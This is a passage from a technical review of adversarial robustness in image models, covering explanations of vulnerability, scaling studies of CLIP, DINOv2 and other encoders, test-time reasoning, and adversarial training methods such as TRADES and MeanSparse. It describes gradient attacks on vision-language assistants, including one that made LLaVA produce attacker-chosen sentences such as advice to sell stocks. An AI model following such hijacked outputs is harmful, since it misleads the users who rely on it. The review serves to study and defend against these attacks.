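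To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises p(c | x) until it passes 0.9. They then measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is k. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network it came to about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20.

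For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the set of images classified with at least 80% confidence had over 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the set for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" had over 135,000 dimensions, and a caption of random letters gave much the same result. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 with simple captions, so CLIP's set probably leaves out most real pictures of bedrooms.

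A simplified model connects dimension with distance. If the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds one sixth to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The model gets the trend right but not the scale: a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while a perturbation within 8/255 in ℓ∞ has a length of at most 1.7.

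Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. The sampled sets also lay farther from both random noise and real photographs as robust accuracy rose. Samples from the less robust networks looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few classes produced recognisable animals, including a deer from a set with a participation ratio of 80. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

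This correlation is limited evidence about cause, partly because of how the samples are produced. Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any of these networks, because a small enough change to an image with 95% confidence leaves it above 90%. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread. Each sample starts as noise and needs only a slight change to reach 90% confidence on a highly vulnerable network, so it stays close to where it started. A million images of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the figures for the undefended networks. The high dimension may therefore be just another measure of the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

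The results for robust networks are more informative, because their samples must move far from the noise and sometimes end up looking like the class. But adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the narrower set. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Training a network to do this and then measuring its robust accuracy would test the causal claim.

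### Which explanations are compatible

Fragile features and superposition can coexist, because the first is a property of the data and the second is a way for the network to store features. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain the mislabelled-image experiment. They argue that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. Both accounts predict the experiment's result, so it can't distinguish between them. They differ on where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the pattern itself. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature may be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that does not.

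The number of input values cannot be the whole explanation. All 18 CIFAR-10 networks had 3,072 inputs, yet their robustness varied greatly, and Nakkiran's squares, which have the same number of inputs, can be classified robustly with nearly perfect accuracy. Every other account is compatible with the weaker claim that more inputs give an attacker more small contributions to combine. The perceptual manifold account is also compatible with the others, perhaps because it describes the result of vulnerability more than its source. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks compress the whole manifold instead of just ignoring certain features, but a network that stopped responding to thousands of fragile patterns might well show the same compression.

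The explanations differ more in what they imply for a remedy. If fragile features carry real information, a network that stops using them may lose clean accuracy. If superposition is the cause, Gorton and Lewis expect a robust network to store fewer features, because features stored without overlap take up more capacity, and a larger network should then have an advantage. Flaws peculiar to one network might disappear with better training alone, but by Crawford and colleagues' count they account for only 0.2% of the successful examples at the standard budget.

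## What scale does without adversarial training

The undefended WideResNet-28-10, which falls from 94.78% clean accuracy to zero under AutoAttack at 8/255, was trained on 50,000 small photographs. Ordinary training has since grown to billions of images and billions of parameters, but larger models still fail almost completely against attacks that follow their gradients, though they cope better with disturbances that ignore how the model works. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) judged in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that larger pre-training had brought limited gains in robustness, if any. There were reasons to hope for more. A model that has seen far more dogs might rely less on faint textures, and a larger network can store its features with less overlap, which should help if superposition causes the vulnerability.

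### White-box attacks on web-scale encoders

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions instead of a fixed set of labels. To use it as a classifier, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption best matches the image. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked this classifier with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks. At 2/255, half the perturbation budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 0.0%. Its average accuracy on thirteen other datasets, which range from cars to satellite images, fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

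Larger versions of CLIP did no better. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran the same two attacks at 2/255 on ViT-L/14 (about 430 million parameters), ViT-H/14 (about a billion) and the still larger ViT-g/14. Clean accuracy rose slightly with size, from 76.4% to 77.2% and 77.8%, but robust accuracy was 0.0% for all three. After adversarial fine-tuning of their image encoders, the same models kept between 41.8% and 48.4% robust accuracy, so the task is not impossible at this budget. The zeros also fit the finding of Salvatore and colleagues that the images CLIP matches strongly to a caption spread through most of the dimensions of image space.

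Assistants that receive images through CLIP have the same weakness. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that connects CLIP to a language model, answered 74.5% of questions about ordinary photographs correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced this to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. Using 10,000 gradient steps per image, they also made it produce exact sentences of their choice, including advice to sell one's stocks, in all 150 attempts at 2/255. The attack succeeded much less often with 500 steps, so a quicker test would have made the model look far safer than it was.

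DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, is trained on images without labels or captions. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) covers all eight released versions, in four sizes from small to giant, and describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable". Its attack, 30 steps of PGD at 8/255, distorted the encoder's output without aiming at any particular label, so it could harm any classifier built on top. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the small DINOv2 held up well against blur, JPEG compression, mirroring and loss of colour, but plain PGD ruined its performance on every measure.

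### A trend across 36 models

The most extensive evidence that scale helps comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 image models on ImageNet classes. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and the models from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. They averaged it over six types of test:

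- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the image, like those in some CAPTCHAs
- similar patterns made of polygons
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions of a standard test set, ImageNet-C
- paintings, embroidery, sketches and other renditions of the same classes, from ImageNet-R

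On average, ASR fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line for parameters is

ASR = −13.39 · log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18.

The line predicts an ASR of about 42% for a model with 25 million parameters, about the size of a ResNet-50, and about 20% for one with 1.1 billion. Individual models can be far from the line. The largest DINOv2, with 1.14 billion parameters, had the lowest ASR of all at 10.3%, about half of what the line predicts.

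The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the largest model tested, and is negative beyond that, which is impossible for a success rate. There is also no reason to expect perfect scores on images this badly obscured, since people make mistakes on them too. The line therefore summarises the models Zimmerli and colleagues tested and should not be used to forecast results for larger ones.

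The effect of data is harder to isolate, because larger models usually train on more images. The correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they obtained

ASR = −0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters) + 137.67,

so nearly all the apparent benefit of data went to model size. This may understate what data does. Two of their models were CLIP ViT-L/14 networks trained on collections built by the same method, MetaCLIP. The one trained on 400 million images had an average ASR of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion had 24.3%. That is about 3.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the simpler estimate, though it is only one pair.

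The choice of images and the training recipe can matter more than the number of images. Two other large CLIP models, each trained on 2 billion images, had average ASRs of 24.0% and 18.5%. DINOv2 was trained on only 142 million carefully selected images, yet its largest version did slightly better than the best SigLIP models, which were trained on 155 times as many. Neither fitted line can separate the effects of these choices from the effect of scale, because the 36 models came from many laboratories and differ in many ways besides size.

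Training on the type of disturbance being tested can also make up for a large difference in model size. In a simpler task with ten classes, six people classified more than 93% of the images correctly even under the heaviest polygon mask. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2%, and a DINOv2 with more than three times as many parameters scored 86.5%. A ResNet-50 that Zimmerli and colleagues had fine-tuned on a fainter mask with a different pattern reached 87.2%. Its robustness carried over to new shapes and rotations, but not to masks in unfamiliar colours.

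### Average case and worst case

None of the six tests looks for the weak points of the model it is testing. Zimmerli and colleagues call them black-box attacks, but the same mask or corruption goes to every model, and nobody adjusts it after seeing the model's answer. There is also no limit on the size of the change, and many of the alterations are obvious. The tests thus measure average-case robustness, the error rate when a disturbance t comes from some fixed distribution Q:

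average-case error = P_{x, t∼Q} [ f(t(x)) ≠ y ].

The worst-case error is the percentage of images for which at least one change within the budget leads to a wrong answer, so it equals 100% minus the robust accuracy.

The linear classifier in the first section shows how much average-case and worst-case error can differ, even when the disturbances are the same size. At 8/255, random signs changed its score by about 0.017, while the computed perturbation changed it by 0.96. Suppose an image's score is 0.5 above the threshold. Random noise would have to change the score by nearly 30 times the typical amount to alter the answer, so the average-case error on that image is practically zero, yet the computed perturbation succeeds every time. A larger model could raise the scores of its correct classes and become even more reliable under random noise while remaining vulnerable in the direction that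 the attacker uses.

Real models show the same gap. The CLIP model that Schlarmann and colleagues attacked correctly classified 87.9% of the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, one of the six tests in the 36-model study. A perturbation of 2/255 on the same images reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Plain PGD defeats every size of DINOv2, the leader of the 36-model study.

A model can still fail badly on some tests in a fixed set when its average ASR is much lower. The CLIP model with an average ASR of 18.5% had an ASR of only 6.3% on artistic renditions, but 69.8% on the most opaque circle pattern. The most damaging test for all 36 models was a geometric mask. An attacker who can choose among two dozen ready-made alterations can therefore succeed much more often than the average suggests, and an attacker who uses gradients can choose among vastly more.

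The trend is still useful for predicting how well a model will perform with fog, bad cameras or unusual backgrounds. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether it would hold for gradient-based attacks. The CLIP results suggest that it does not, at least at the usual budgets, where robust accuracy stays at zero and there is no trend to fit. Scale might still slightly increase the perturbation an attack needs, but a test at a single budget cannot show this. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) also found that larger text classifiers without safety training were not consistently harder to attack.

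### Reasoning at test time

A model can also use more compute when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1 models from attacks without training them on those attacks. On many text tasks with a clear right answer, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

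They also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, which they call o1-v, on Attack-Bard, a dataset of 200 photographs that Dong and colleagues had perturbed in 2023 to mislead Google's Bard. Dong and colleagues had computed the perturbations on several surrogate models, with a budget of 16/255, so for o1-v this was a transfer attack. More reasoning helped only a little, reducing the attack success rate from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning time shown, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*.

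Part of that improvement may reflect better general accuracy rather than robustness. Zaremba and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including any that o1-v would have given on the original photograph, and longer reasoning also raised its accuracy on unaltered images. The perturbations were designed for other models. The remaining 39% shows that reasoning did not fully stop even these, but it does not show how o1-v would fare against an attack made for it.

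McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning fails here because it starts from the image encoder's output. In one example, they gave LLaVA-1.5 an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and it described the picture as an abstract image of a person swimming. They passed this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, which answered "seashore" with both small and large reasoning budgets. A description from Delta2, a version of LLaVA with extensive adversarial training, mentioned a black bird, and Claude then answered correctly with the larger budget.

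If this account is right, reasoning should help more when the encoder is already robust. McDonald and colleagues used Attack-Bard to compare models' direct answers with their answers after a written chain of thought. They tested Delta2, FARE (a version of LLaVA whose encoder had undergone lighter adversarial fine-tuning), and two much larger models with no such training. The figures are accuracies without and with the chain of thought.

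| Model | Adversarial training | Possible answers | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 30 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | light | 30 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | extensive | 30 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | none | 1,000 | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | none | 1,000 | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

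Only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly on the attacked images at the 0.01 level that McDonald and colleagues had chosen. But the test used 200 images, and the gains of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen, with p-values of 0.042 and 0.013, would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05, so the division between the models is less sharp than the 0.01 level suggests. The models differed much more clearly in their accuracy without any reasoning. Delta2 did as well on attacked images as on unaltered ones, while the two largest models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, lost more than half their accuracy.

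McDonald and colleagues also tested a single reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion parameters, with its original image encoder and with an adversarially fine-tuned version. They forced the model to use a set number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per image, and averaged 30 runs because the dataset is so small. Extra reasoning helped little with the original encoder but brought a significant gain with the fine-tuned one. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison between different models, because only the encoder changed.

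McDonald and colleagues also attacked the LLaVA models directly, using PGD to force a chosen wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. These models do not reason at length, so they added compute in a cruder way, by repeating a sentence in the prompt that stated the correct answer and told the model to trust the text over the image. At 64/255, a very large budget, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-1.5, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. At 16/255, the attack on LLaVA-1.5 still needed only 7.0 steps with the repetitions, while Delta2 withstood all 100 steps even without them. The higher step counts mean that the attack took more computation, but they are not evidence of robustness, since an attacker with access to the gradients can take more steps.

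Newer models can reason with internal vectors instead of written words, and some can zoom in on or highlight parts of an image while reasoning. Zooming and highlighting may not help if the attack affects every view of the image. In a case study in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a nearly invisible perturbation led such a model to a wrong answer, and neither zooming nor highlighting recovered the evidence it needed.

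## Adversarial training and what it costs

Ordinary training leaves even very large models with almost no accuracy under a gradient-based attack. Adversarial training teaches the network to correctly classify images from attacks generated against it throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues later gave it the form that most current work uses. The method produces by far the most robust models on RobustBench, but it takes much more computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

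### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training on its results. If an image's worst-case cross-entropy loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere within the budget, so the image has no adversarial example there.

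In practice, training approximates the inner maximum with PGD. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general procedure. With typical settings for CIFAR-10, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within 8/255 of the original.
3. Hold θ fixed and run ten PGD steps of size 2/255, changing the images to raise the loss.
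4. Hold the perturbed images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to θ, using the correct labels.
5. Move θ slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the perturbed images.

The network changes with every update, so each new batch needs a fresh attack. Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant even though it depends on θ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the loss at the worst-case perturbation is also the gradient of the maximum loss. Strictly, the theorem applies only when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, and neither condition holds in training.

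An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another such pair, so a training step with ten PGD steps takes eleven pairs, including the one for the final update. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of pretrained models, puts the computation for adversarial training at ten times that of ordinary training.

Using a single inner step would save most of this computation, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with FGSM and tested at their training budget. At 4/255, the network had 61.58% robust accuracy. At 8/255, it classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones, because it had learned to resist only the one-step attack and other adversarial examples remained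 within the budget. Starting the step from a random point gave 35.77% robust accuracy at 8/255 but failed again at 10/255, and the best one-step variant reached 42.43% at 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with ten steps, even the smaller ResNet-18 reached 44.28%, with a clean accuracy of 85.04%.

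Adversarially trained networks also overfit more severely than ordinary ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 54.37% after 91 passes, then fell to 45.29%. By the end, robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. Stopping early avoids the decline, but the size of the gap suggests that 50,000 training images are too few.

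### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed images. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), treats clean and robust accuracy as separate aims. It starts from an exact split of the robust error, the share of images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

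The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point it classifies differently. For instance, a network with 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy has a natural error of 6.75% and a boundary error of 22.56%.

The TRADES loss has one term for each:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖≤ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

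Here L is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. The second term, which doesn't use the label, penalises changes in the network's output under attack. This pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

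With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a million generated images as extra training data. Raising β from 2 to 5 reduced clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising β to 8 lowered both, to 90.25% and 63.19%. The useful range of β was therefore narrow, at least with this much data.

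### Training on generated images

Wang and colleagues address the shortage of images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of denoising steps. Their generator for CIFAR-10 was trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 training images. They generated images class by class, so every image came with a label. To get a million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier recognised most confidently. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

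Generated images make up most of each batch, but an epoch still contains 50,000 images, so it takes no more computation than before. With the largest sets, 10,000 of these images are real and 40,000 are generated. The network trains with TRADES, using β = 5 and ten PGD steps, along with two smaller techniques, weight averaging and label smoothing. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters, which smooths out fluctuations from individual updates. Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Label smoothing raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%.

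The generated images matter far more. Training with a million of them raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 from a peak of 54.37% to 63.35% and almost eliminated overfitting. Common ways of varying the real images, such as blanking out a patch or pasting in part of another picture, brought no further gain.

The largest network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. It reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from the previous best without outside data of 88.74% and 66.11%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. Training the classifier to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's gave consistent further improvements.

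### Current scores and MeanSparse

In July 2026, the best models in all four RobustBench categories that Bunzel examined used MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The table gives accuracy before and after the modification. The CIFAR-100 and ℓ2 models were trained with Wang and colleagues' recipe.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
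|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

MeanSparse leaves all the trained weights alone. It inserts an operator before each activation function, the simple non-linear step that follows a layer's weighted sums. One pass through the training set gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, which is one of the layer's feature maps. The operator then replaces a value a as follows:

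a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a → a otherwise.

If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α = 0.25, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0, while 1.2 passes through unchanged. The rationale is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can add many of them together. Amini and colleagues use a single α for the whole network and search for the value that gives the most robustness without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy, often around 0.2. The method works only in combination with adversarial training. Without that training, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 using the method still fell to zero under attack at 8/255.

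The operator also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. It is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero, which hides information from the attacker. Gonçalves and colleagues note that later work found the same problem in k-WTA, an earlier defence that kept only the largest activations in each layer.

Amini and colleagues ran two checks on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with α = 0.2, so the gain does not come only from defeating gradient-based attacks. Gradient-based attacks were still stronger, reducing accuracy to 50.37%. If gradients had become useless, the gradient-free attack would usually have been the stronger one. The second check used an adaptive attack, a version of PGD with a penalty for changing features that the operator would block. Under 50 steps of PGD, accuracy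 was 51.56% for the original network and 53.89% for the modified one. The adaptive attack reduced the modified network's accuracy to 53.56%, so most of the gain remained.

This is some evidence of real robustness, but the penalty steers the attack around the flat regions without restoring the missing gradients. A more direct test keeps the operator in place when computing the network's outputs but treats it as a pass-through during backpropagation. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) applied this test to a different defence with a similar thresholding step, and that defence's robustness held. Amini and colleagues did not report such a test for MeanSparse, and they did not run their adaptive attack on the record models. In July 2026 RobustBench still listed the original AutoAttack figures for these models. The doubt is mainly about the gain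 of 1.6 to 2.6 points, since the underlying networks were already at or near the top.

As of July 2026, no newer model had overtaken these, and the latest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Some later methods have improved much smaller networks. Gonçalves and colleagues raised the ResNet-18 mentioned above from 44.28% to 47.28% with a module that rescales activations. The record models are slow to test. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on an H100 graphics processor to test the ImageNet model on 1,000 images.

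Models can rank differently under a faster attack than under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for RobustBench's ImageNet models on 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Under 100 steps of PGD, one WideResNet had 48.4% accuracy and a small transformer had 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the transformer was ahead, with 43.1% to the WideResNet's 42.4%.

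### The loss in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, which hides how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models with that of ordinary ones. It subtracts a reference accuracy from each model's own, using several references: the best, the median and the top ten ordinary models on public leaderboards, the best ordinary model up to the same year, and an ordinary network with the same architecture. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

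| Category | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the average network made robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 misclassifies 12.5% of unaltered images, about two and a half times the rate of a matched ordinary network, which misclassifies about 5%.

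The comparison by architecture is the fairest of these, because the best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in much more than their training objective. The ImageNet reference of 91.0% belongs to CoCa, which learned from billions of images. Bunzel warns that the leaderboard's labels for extra data may be imperfect, and they are evidently unreliable, because his reference for models without extra data is also 91.0%.

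Matching by architecture also has problems. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with the exact architecture and used a related one. For example, the WideResNet-70-16 is compared with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. This is why the best ℓ2 model scores 0.17 points above its ordinary counterpart. Many robust models were also trained on millions of generated images, while the matched networks were not. Extra data raises clean accuracy, so the matched gaps may understate how much adversarial training itself lowers it.

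The loss of accuracy on clean images has shrunk. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. But the ten most robust models in each category still averaged 5.7 to 21.2 points below the best ordinary model.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that no training method can always avoid this loss. They built a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y otherwise. Each of the many weak features follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

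Suppose that there are 900 weak features and η = 0.1. Their average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√900 ≈ 0.033, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 moves the mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the same classifier is now wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

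δ · p / (1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The weak features are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and a robust classifier has to give up the information in them.

The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. People can still label attacked photographs, which suggests that the patterns that survive small perturbations identify the object almost every time. If so, p is close to 1 and the bound allows high accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

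Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that clean accuracy can also fall because the training data are limited, even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Their remedy, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary network and uses it to label additional images. The robust network then learns from these labels and the original ones, and is penalised when its answers under attack differ from the ordinary network's. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robust error partly causes the conflict, because it requires the same output for every perturbation within the budget, even where the true class probabilities change.

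Results with generated images partly support the explanation that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because data is limited. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a million extra images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 from 84.55% to 91.13% and also made it more robust, so the two aims were not in direct conflict at that level. With 20 million generated images and six times as much training, the best robust version reached 92.44%. An ordinary network of the same architecture, trained only on the real images, reached 96.15%, so more data has reduced the loss of accuracy by more than half but has not eliminated it.

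Changes to the training method have helped less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to improve clean and robust accuracy at once. In one of its comparisons, its method beat the best of four earlier methods by less than half a percent in AutoAttack accuracy and by about a third of a percent or less in clean accuracy. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy of 95.23% is the highest of the 98 models Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it is still 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model.

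### Fine-tuning pretrained encoders

Training from scratch with ten attack steps is rarely practical for a model that has already learned from billions of images. The alternative is to take the finished encoder and train it adversarially for a short time. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues applied to CLIP, needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ the one in training, it minimises

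max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

The new encoder learns to give an attacked image the same representation that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. CLIP's text encoder, or a language model attached to CLIP, can then work with the new encoder without retraining.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained encoders with 5 to 90 million parameters on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers, cars and satellite images. It adversarially fine-tunes each encoder with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, using the plain min-max loss and TRADES separately. The three training schedules are 50 epochs updating all the weights, five epochs updating all the weights, and 50 epochs updating only a new final layer. The tests cover unaltered images, attacks in three norms, and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

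The best result came from a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, that had ordinary supervised pretraining on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet and was then trained for 50 epochs with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and tests. The same architecture with CLIP pretraining came fourth in the main ranking and second by total accuracy. The best total accuracy with the full 50-epoch schedule was 53% higher than the best from training only a new final layer, and 61% higher than the best after five epochs.

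Encoders with adversarial pretraining took the top three places in both of the schedules that used less computation, but the best of them ranked ninth with the full schedule. A robust starting point therefore helps most when little computation is available for fine-tuning. TRADES beat the plain loss overall, and its advantage grew with encoder size. The study included only three encoders with pure CLIP-style pretraining and none above 90 million parameters, so its ranking may not hold for the largest models.

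### Perturbations not seen in training

Adversarial training gives some robustness to perturbations larger than those used in training, but accuracy falls steadily as they grow. Amini and colleagues ran their checks on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Before they modified it, the model classified 84.59% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 68.88% at 4/255, 49.12% at 8/255, 28.12% at 12/255 and 11.97% at 16/255. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 without adversarial training fell to 4.86% at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255.

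Protection also carries over to some other norms. The same network was 59.98% accurate under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, although it had not been trained on them. This is a fairly easy case, because the ℓ∞ perturbations used in training can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7, more than three times that budget.

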